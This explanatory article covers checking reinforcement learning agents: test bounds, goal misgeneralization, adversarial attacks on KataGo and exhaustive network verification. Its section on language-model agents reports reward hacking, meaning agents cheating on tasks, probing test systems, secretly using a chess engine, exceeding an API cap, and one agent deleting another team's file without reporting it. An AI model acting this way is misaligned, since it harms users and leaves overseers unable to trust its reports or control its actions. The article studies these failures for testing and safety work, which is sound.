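# Opaque reinforcement learning agents and methods for making them meet engineers' requirements

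## Trained agents, requirements and ways to check them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. Nobody has to supply the correct action for each situation, so the method suits problems where good behaviour is easier to score than to describe, such as walking, driving or managing network traffic.

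Training usually produces a neural network, a long list of numbers that turns what the agent observes into an action. Engineers cannot tell what the agent will do by reading these numbers, and a high score does not show its behavior in the detail they need. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles and a network controller that raises average bandwidth while exceeding its delay limits.

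Training can raise an agent's score while making it break a requirement more often. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports on language-model agents with a cap on their use of an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Before training, the agent broke the cap in 27.1% of 48 attempts. After training on the task alone, its score for useful work rose from 0.675 to 0.908, but it broke the cap in 75.0% of attempts. A safety-trained version broke the cap in 8.3% of attempts and scored 0.689 for useful work.

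### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The return from time $t$ onwards is the sum of the later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

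$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward received a hundred steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is averaged in this way because the environment, the policy or both may be random. Often the agent observes only part of the state, as a robot with short-range sensors does. The process is then called "partially observable", and the policy must choose actions based on observations instead of the full state.

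In a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state, which anyone can read. Large problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) names deep networks as a main reason recent AI models are opaque.

The same description covers language models trained with rewards. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as the policy, the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition just appends that token, and the reward typically comes only at the end, for instance as a mark for a correct answer. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead count a whole response as one action, which makes ordinary training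 on single responses a one-step problem. A model that calls tools or browses the web acts over many steps, in surroundings it only partly observes. In both accounts, the policy is stored in weights and trained for expected return. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also places the language model inside the agent's loop as its policy. These networks are millions of times larger than a small robot's, but engineers face the same kind of problem with both.

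### A policy of 483 numbers

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies that steer a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot, to a target without a map. The network has nine inputs. Seven are distance readings from lidar, a laser range sensor. These readings are spaced 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot and reach one metre. The other two inputs are the angle and distance to the target. The robot's three possible actions are to move forward 5 cm, turn left 30° and turn right 30°.

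Between inputs and actions lie two hidden layers of 16 units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The last layer computes a score for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. The count of weights and biases is short:

- first hidden layer: 9 × 16 + 16 = 160
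- second hidden layer: 16 × 16 + 16 = 272
- output layer: 16 × 3 + 3 = 51

That makes 483 parameters. At each time step the reward is $3(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the target, so the robot gains reward by approaching the target and loses a little at every time step. Reaching the target adds 1, and a collision subtracts 1.

Suppose the weight from the leftmost lidar reading to the fifth hidden unit is 0.7. An engineer can't tell from that weight alone whether an open space on the left makes the robot turn left. The answer also depends on whether the fifth unit is above zero for the present readings, on the sixteen weights leading out of it, on which units in the next layer are above zero, and on the weights from those units to the three scores. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula that a person could read. However,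 32 units allow up to $2^{32}$ patterns of activity, about 4.3 billion. Many of them can never occur, but each one that does has its own formula, and any of those formulas might steer the robot into a wall.

### Four sources of opacity

Training does not give the weights labelled meanings. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) describe a less trivial case of different networks behaving identically in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained several networks on the same expert decisions and used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach, to pick out those that behaved identically. They then ranked the inputs by their influence on each network's choices, and found that networks with identical behaviour could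 have different rankings. An explanation of how one network works internally therefore need not hold for another that behaves the same way.

Another problem is that very different policies can earn the same return. If only the Turtlebot's final rewards are counted, a policy that reaches the target in 96% of runs and collides in 4% earns 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 on average. One that reaches it in 92% and harmlessly runs out of time in the rest also earns 0.92. Which of the two training produces may be a matter of luck. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeating training with ten random seeds on 18 simulated control tasks gave high returns but very different policies. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.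 The paper's training method reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold with little loss of return. That makes debugging more dependable, though policies that agree can all break the same rule. Amir and colleagues kept 780 Turtlebot policies that had each succeeded at least 96% of the time, and these also differed in which requirements they met.

An agent's actions also affect which states it encounters, both during and after training, whereas an image classifier's test images are chosen by someone else. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes one consequence in a simulated maze of four rooms. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, changed the policy based on early, badly wrong estimates of how valuable certain places were. The new policy avoided those places, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates.

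Faults can stay hidden in the same way. If the Turtlebot rarely comes close to an obstacle on its left, its runs contain almost no evidence of what it would do there. *VESPA* (2026), which presents a method for repairing unsafe policies, notes that standard training reaches the states that lead to rare violations only by chance, and perhaps never. A deployed agent may still reach them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, explains that small departures from the recorded behaviour compound at each step, with an error factor that depends on $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a worst case, but it shows why good behaviour in familiar states is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in unfamiliar ones.

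Engineers who find a fault can train the agent further on the situations where it occurs, but this can disturb other behaviour because each weight affects what the agent does in many situations. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents learning Atari games with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action and prefers the one with the highest estimate. A single update of the weights changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

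In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) report an attempted repair that made a driving policy less safe overall. The original policy was safe in 1,464 of 1,708 simulated scenarios and unsafe in 244. They retrained all its weights on scenarios that it had driven unsafely. The retrained policy handled 111 of the 244 (45.5%) safely but became unsafe in 593 of the 1,464, so the number of unsafe scenarios roughly tripled, to 726. An engineer who re-tested only the 244 would have recorded an improvement. The training data left out everything the policy already did well, and adding scenarios it handled safely would presumably have reduced the damage.

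### What engineers ask for

A requirement is an engineer's statement of what the agent must or must not do. Someone has to translate it into a specification, a form that a computer can check. The difficulty depends largely on how much of a run the requirement covers.

Single-step safety concerns one observation and one action. Amir and colleagues require that the Turtlebot not move forward when an obstacle is less than 185 mm straight ahead and the robot has room to turn. For the network, this means "forward" must not get the highest score when the central lidar reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 and the other six readings and the distance to the target are all at least 0.2.

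Enforcing a safety requirement that spans several steps takes a memory of earlier steps. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) worked with Aurora, an agent that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. To keep it from crowding out other senders, they wrote a scenario rule, which is a small program that watches the agent's actions and declares some of them blocked. Their rule forbids three rate increases in a row, so whether an increase is allowed depends on the two actions before it. "Never collide" is also a multi-step requirement in most traffic, because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. In one scenario that Guan and Li replayed, their estimate of the policy's long-run safety fell below its threshold at 9.0 seconds, and the car entered an unsafe state at 14.1 seconds.

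Both kinds are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to show a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the Turtlebot reaches its target. A finite run normally can't show that this property is violated, because the robot might still arrive later. Amir and colleagues partly got round this by searching for loops instead of checking the full property. Their policies are deterministic, so a robot that turns right, turns left and returns to exactly the same readings will repeat those turns forever. This check is weaker, since a robot that never loops on the spot can still wander about and miss the target.

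Some requirements limit an average. For example, engineers might allow the Turtlebot an average of at most one pass per run within 20 cm of an obstacle. If $c_t$ is 1 at each such pass and 0 otherwise, the specification is $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le 1$. No single run can violate it, because it limits only the average over runs. A robot that makes ten close passes in every tenth run and none in the others still meets it, so this form is wrong for anything that must never happen.

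### What a check consists of

A check consists of a statement, a procedure for testing it, and the set of situations the procedure covers. To check the Turtlebot's collision rule, for example, an engineer can run the robot through a few hundred simulated arenas and count collisions to get a violation rate, the share of steps or runs in which the robot breaks the rule. That rate holds for arenas like those, but the robot's behavior on sensor readings that never came up in the runs remains untested.

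A verifier checks the same statement for every input within set bounds. It takes the network, the bounds and the negation of the required behaviour, and searches for an input within the bounds that makes the network violate the requirement. Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output should always stay below 7. The input (0, 2) gives 22, so the verifier returns it as a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, the verifier has proved the property for all inputs within the bounds. For the collision rule, these are all combinations of readings in the stated ranges, including some that the robot may never meet. However, the result applies to one decision at a time and does not show how often violations occur.

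The model checker that Gross and colleagues used computes exact probabilities over whole runs and can check, for example, whether the chance of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. It needs a formal model of the environment as well as the policy, and its results are only as good as that model.

### Where a requirement can enter

Engineers can introduce a requirement at four points. The simplest is the reward, which they reduce whenever the agent breaks the rule. The Turtlebot's penalty of 1 for a collision is an example. This approach needs no extra components, but the agent may still break the rule if doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that safety is more than another reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, or may not translate into a smooth penalty.

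Under a cost limit, the agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total of a separate cost signal below a cap. Engineers choose how many violations to tolerate, and the training algorithm sets how heavily to penalise them. This suits requirements that are already stated as budgets.

A run-time filter, or shield, checks each decision as the agent makes it. *RECREG* (2026) trains two policies side by side, one for the task and one as a backup. When the shield overrides the task policy, the backup supplies the action. A shield can stop a bad action whatever the network has learned, but only if it recognises the action as bad.

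Engineers can also check a policy after training, which leaves the network unchanged. They can use the result to choose among finished policies, as Amir and colleagues did, or to send a policy back for more training. *VESPA*'s verification either proves the policy safe or returns regions that the policy can reach and from which a later violation is inevitable. A set share of the new training runs then start inside those regions. Since retraining can break behavior that used to work, the repaired policy needs the whole check again.

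## Tests of how trained agents behave

If engineers run the Turtlebot through 300 simulated arenas and count no collisions, its true collision rate may be zero, but a robot that collides once in a thousand runs would produce the same record about three times in four. A record with no violations therefore gives an upper bound on the violation rate but does not show how far below that bound the rate is.

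### The ceiling after a clean record

Let $p$ be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives is the one for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

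If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs, gives an approximate bound of 1%. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence level, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The "95% confidence" in this bound means a policy that breaks the rule in more than 1% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without breaking it. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular policy breaks the rule in less than 1% of runs. The distinction matters when engineers test many policies and keep the best. If they tested 780 policies, as many as Amir and colleagues kept, and every one collided in 1% of runs, about 38 would still complete 300 runs without a collision by luck. Testing the chosen policy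 on a fresh set of runs solves this.

The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, 300 runs from the same starting point are one run repeated 300 times. More importantly, $p$ depends on both the policy and the situations it meets. If the robot moves from office corridors to a warehouse, $p$ may change to anything between 0 and 1, and extra test runs in corridors won't reveal the new value.

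### When the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a case where the tests and the later use differ in a single respect. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

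The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, getting the coin and going right had led to the same place. An engineer who tested a trained agent on thousands of new levels of the original kind would have seen nothing wrong, and the 3/n bound would have been correct for levels with the coin at the end.

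Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what the reward was for. In a failure of skill, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of $\tau$ summed over many possible goals, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability summed over many possible policies that need not have a goal. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its runs, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, where the researchers could do the calculation, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.067 for one that got stuck. The calculation is intractable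 for environments as large as CoinRun, so diagnosis there depends on watching the agent and testing rival explanations.

One rival explanation was that the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. The researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. However, the critic, the part of the network that PPO trains to estimate future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin during the same training.

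The reward used in training may leave open which feature of a goal an agent learns to pursue. In a test with mazes, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over only the last fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. By contrast, *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and still ran past it when it was elsewhere. Varying the feature that will change helps, but somebody has to identify that feature beforehand.

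These results are several years old and come from small games, but the same kind of mismatch is easy to find in engineering. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark of deliberately faulty agents. It includes a data-centre cooling agent trained on summer weather but used in winter, and a traffic-light controller trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour. Neither has a bug in its code. The paper is a proposal and has no results yet.

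### Opponents that search for weaknesses

A tester who moved the coin in CoinRun would have seen the failure immediately. Other failures occur only after a long and unusual sequence of events, which random tests almost never produce. The best-known examples come from experiments on the board game Go between 2022 and 2024.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. In training it could also run KataGo's network on any position and use the output to predict KataGo's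 replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, where KataGo chose moves from its network alone and did not look ahead. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. By the 3/n rule, its chance of losing was at most 0.3%.

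Researchers then trained a new adversary against the defended version of KataGo, and the adversary won all 1,048 games. KataGo's weights and the new rule had not changed. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, KataGo with the passing rule still lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. With ten million steps per move, KataGo without the rule lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

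KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then won 0 of 50 games against a version from May 2023. That result still allows a win rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence, but the bigger problem was again that the opponent could change. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was now searching more than a hundred times as many steps per move.

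In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps per move. These win rates are lower than the original attack's, and Wang and colleagues had already found that the attacker needed more computing for each gain, so the defences did make the attack harder. But testing KataGo against existing adversaries still did not show how it would fare against later ones. A trained adversary is a much better test than random play, but its failure to win does not prove the agent safe. Automated searches on other networks can likewise miss violations that a verifier finds.

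### Language-model agents and the rules of a task

Developers and outside testers now run similar tests on language models that carry out tasks with computer tools. The requirement is that the agent keep to the task's rules, and the violation they count is cheating, or "reward hacking": passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. (Theorists also give reward hacking a mathematical definition.)

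The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

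OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is too wide to rank it confidently against, for example, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, but Grok 4.7 clearly cheated more often than Opus 5.5.

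Agents that behave very differently can have the same average cheating rate across scenarios. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats in one run out of 25 whatever the task, or from one that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see the second agent cheat constantly. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers spot such differences.

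Repeating a scenario shows how consistently an agent cheats in that situation, but judging how it will behave on new tasks requires many different situations. If an agent never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and these were a random sample of the tasks it will face, the exact form of the bound would still allow it to cheat in up to 11% of such tasks. The scenarios aren't a random sample of anyone's work, though, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to measure hazards. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios match their own use.

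### How much the choice of test changes the rate

Measured rates of cheating can vary widely between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluation group METR as finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, the next version, Opus 4.7, tried to cheat in 9.1% of runs. Changes to the model may explain some of that difference, but the different tasks could easily explain most of it. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate in the AISI tests, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*.

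The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and for four models, added warnings sometimes increased cheating. The agents also changed their methods, searching the web for solutions less and probing the test system more.

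It is sometimes unclear whether an agent broke a rule. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that asks GPT-6 Astra to show its "ability" at chess with a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5 attempts. Those five runs are consistent with a rate of engine use as high as 45%, but the first 20 imply a rate of at least 86% under the original wording, so the definition clearly made a difference. More runs can't settle whether the model cheated in the first 20 or fairly interpreted a vague request, because that depends on the specification.

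Testers also define cheating differently. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, even if they break no written rule.

Testers then have to find the violations. A collision is easy to detect, but cheating may be buried in hundreds of commands. AISI used a language model to review the runs and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the model may have missed cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its software flagged, and likewise warns that the software may have missed others. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect their use. Use of these shortcuts can be counted more reliably, though an agent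 might find one that nobody planted.

Even if a single agent is tested well, the results may not hold for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This breaks both assumptions behind the 3/n bound, because the agents meet situations that the solo tests left out and their violations are no longer independent. A fleet with a low average rate can therefore still have many failures at once. Misbehaviour may also spread between agents outside experiments, since the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had been exchanging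 messages.

### Where testing is strong

Behavioral tests cover the whole system. The Go matches tested KataGo's network together with its search and its passing rule, and a weakness in any of them could lose the game. A trial of a real Turtlebot likewise includes sensor noise, slipping wheels and delays, which checking the network's 483 parameters would leave out.

The 3/n bound on an agent's failure rate doesn't depend on the size of its network, so 300 independent runs without a failure support the same 1% ceiling for a small robot and for the largest language model. Testers don't need to see the weights, so Gray Swan can compare models whose developers keep the weights secret.

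Tests also show which conditions change an agent's behaviour. Hoang added one definition, and in some experiments Vaid changed only whether a teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Because everything else stayed the same, the change in the cheating rate can be attributed to that one difference. Engineers can use such comparisons to decide what to fix.

Finally, tests measure how often a behavior occurs, which engineers need to know for planning. If a delivery robot blocks a doorway in 0.1% of runs and a fleet makes 10,000 runs a month, the operator should expect about ten blocked doorways a month. That may be acceptable if staff are nearby to move the robot, but the same rate of collisions with people would not be.

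## Exhaustive checks of trained networks

A search that finds no violations may have missed one. A verifier can determine whether any input in a stated set causes a violation. Even a small range of lidar readings contains far too many values to try one by one, so the verifier calculates what the network can output over whole ranges of inputs at once.

### The verification query

A query consists of a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs. $P$ defines the situations the engineers care about, and $Q$ is the negation of the requirement. The verifier searches for an input $x_0$ that satisfies

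$$P(x_0) \wedge Q(N(x_0))$$

The verifier returns SAT ("satisfiable") if it finds an input that violates the requirement, called a counterexample, and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") if it proves that none exists. The names are confusing at first because "satisfiable" means that the network fails the requirement. A verifier may also run out of time or memory before it reaches either answer.

For the Turtlebot's rule against driving into an obstacle straight ahead, $P$ is the list of sensor ranges given earlier, and $Q$ is the condition that "forward" scores higher than both turns.

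### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x)$. ReLU is the function that the Turtlebot's hidden units also use, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The output is a safety margin, the score of a safe action minus the score of an unsafe one:

$$m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The requirement is that $m$ stays above zero, so the query asks for an $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ with $m \le 0$.

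Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so $m$ lies between $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$ and $1.5 - 0 - 0 = 1.5$. This range includes values on both sides of zero, so the check is inconclusive. In fact, $m$ can't reach $-0.5$, because both hidden units would have to equal 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic still includes this value because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same $x$.

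Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ solves the problem:

- For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so $m$ lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$.
- For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so $m$ again lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$.

The two halves cover every allowed input, so the margin is always at least 0.5 and the requirement holds.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies on or below the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and that of $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ lies on or below $(1-x)/2$. When the two lines are added, $x$ cancels:

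$$h_1 + h_2 \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad m \ge 0.5$$

Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it and carries the resulting formulas through the layers. It takes more computation than interval arithmetic but keeps some of the dependencies between units' values.

Loose bounds are a serious problem in larger networks. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) compared a network's actual range of outputs with the range that the verifier Neurify calculated before any splitting. The actual range, estimated from ten million inputs, was 0.0091 wide. Neurify's was 11 wide, about 1,200 times too large. Their own method, which runs the network on a few sample inputs, gave 0.0063. That is much closer, but an underestimate can't prove a network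 safe, because the missing part of the range may contain the violation.

### Why the cases multiply, and how solvers prune them

A ReLU network is linear and easy to check once a solver fixes each unit as on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). The solver could therefore verify the network by checking every on-off pattern, but each extra unit doubles the number of patterns. The Turtlebot network has 32 units, which allow up to $2^{32}$ patterns.

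Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases with a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole input set and stops if the bounds prove the requirement. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, by halving an input range or by fixing one ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other, and calculates tighter bounds for each branch. It closes every branch in which the bounds prove the requirement. If it closes a branch of the Turtlebot's network after fixing only three units, it handles $2^{29}$ patterns, more than 500 million, at once.

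Many units never need a split. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input stays positive throughout the query, the unit is always on, and if the input stays negative, the unit is always off. If 20 of the 32 units are stable in this way, at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns remain. Narrower input ranges make more units stable, so verifying a small neighbourhood is usually much faster than verifying the whole input space.

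Some patterns are also contradictory. In the two-unit example, the two units can't both be on, because $x$ and $-x$ can't both be positive. A linear constraint solver detects such contradictions and drops the branch. NeuralSAT, a tool that uses methods from logic solvers, also records which combination of unit states caused a contradiction and skips every other branch that contains the same combination.

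No known method prunes well on every network, because verification is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that a method that answered all verification queries quickly could also quickly solve a huge family of hard puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that shows this connection by turning logic formulas into networks. Suppose a formula contains the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit per clause can output 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units per variable can compute $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, so the query can exclude values in between. Finding an input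 that satisfies the query then means solving the formula.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Practical queries are often much easier than the worst case. A standard test uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units and so up to $2^{300}$ patterns. Originally, verifying each of the test's 186 queries took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

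The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. But success depended heavily on the type of network. α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of 60 queries about image classifiers. Of those 60, 36 were chosen because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds to solve them or had failed to solve them within 1,000 seconds.

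A verifier may have bugs. The competition's organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Even so, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice. The competition therefore included some queries with known answers. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

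Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network calculates with limited precision, so the two may give different results very close to the boundary. The competition's organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed version of standard software and put those that failed by less than 0.0001 in a separate category. Engineers can guard against rounding errors by requiring a much larger margin, such as the 0.5 in the example above.

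### Encoding several steps

To check several decisions in a row, engineers put one copy of the network per step into the query. They also have to state how each observation follows from the previous observation and action. This is difficult for a robot without a map. If the Turtlebot moves forward 5 cm, its new lidar readings depend on the shapes of obstacles it has only partly scanned.

Amir and colleagues avoided the difficulty by concentrating on turns. They set the angle between neighbouring lidar beams to 30°, the angle of a turn. If the readings from left to right are $l_1, \dots, l_7$ and the robot turns right, the next readings are $l_2, \dots, l_8$, and only $l_8$ is new. The target stays at the same distance, and its angle changes by 30°. The researchers call this a sliding window. It rules out impossible sequences, such as an obstacle vanishing during a turn, and usually makes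 the search faster.

One query checks whether the robot can alternate between right and left turns forever, the loop described earlier. Another checks whether it can make twelve right turns in a row, which is a full circle. The second query uses twelve copies of the network, which together have 84 lidar inputs and 384 hidden units, but the sliding window reduces the lidar inputs to twelve unknown distances, one for each direction around the robot. The method works because the robot stays in place, so it doesn't extend to a loop in which the robot drives around a table.

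### The study of 780 policies

Amir and colleagues applied such queries to their 780 policies, all of which had success rates of at least 96% in training. They trained the policies with PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and Reinforce, an older method that directly adjusts the policy to favour actions followed by high returns. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and kept five versions per seed from different stages of training.

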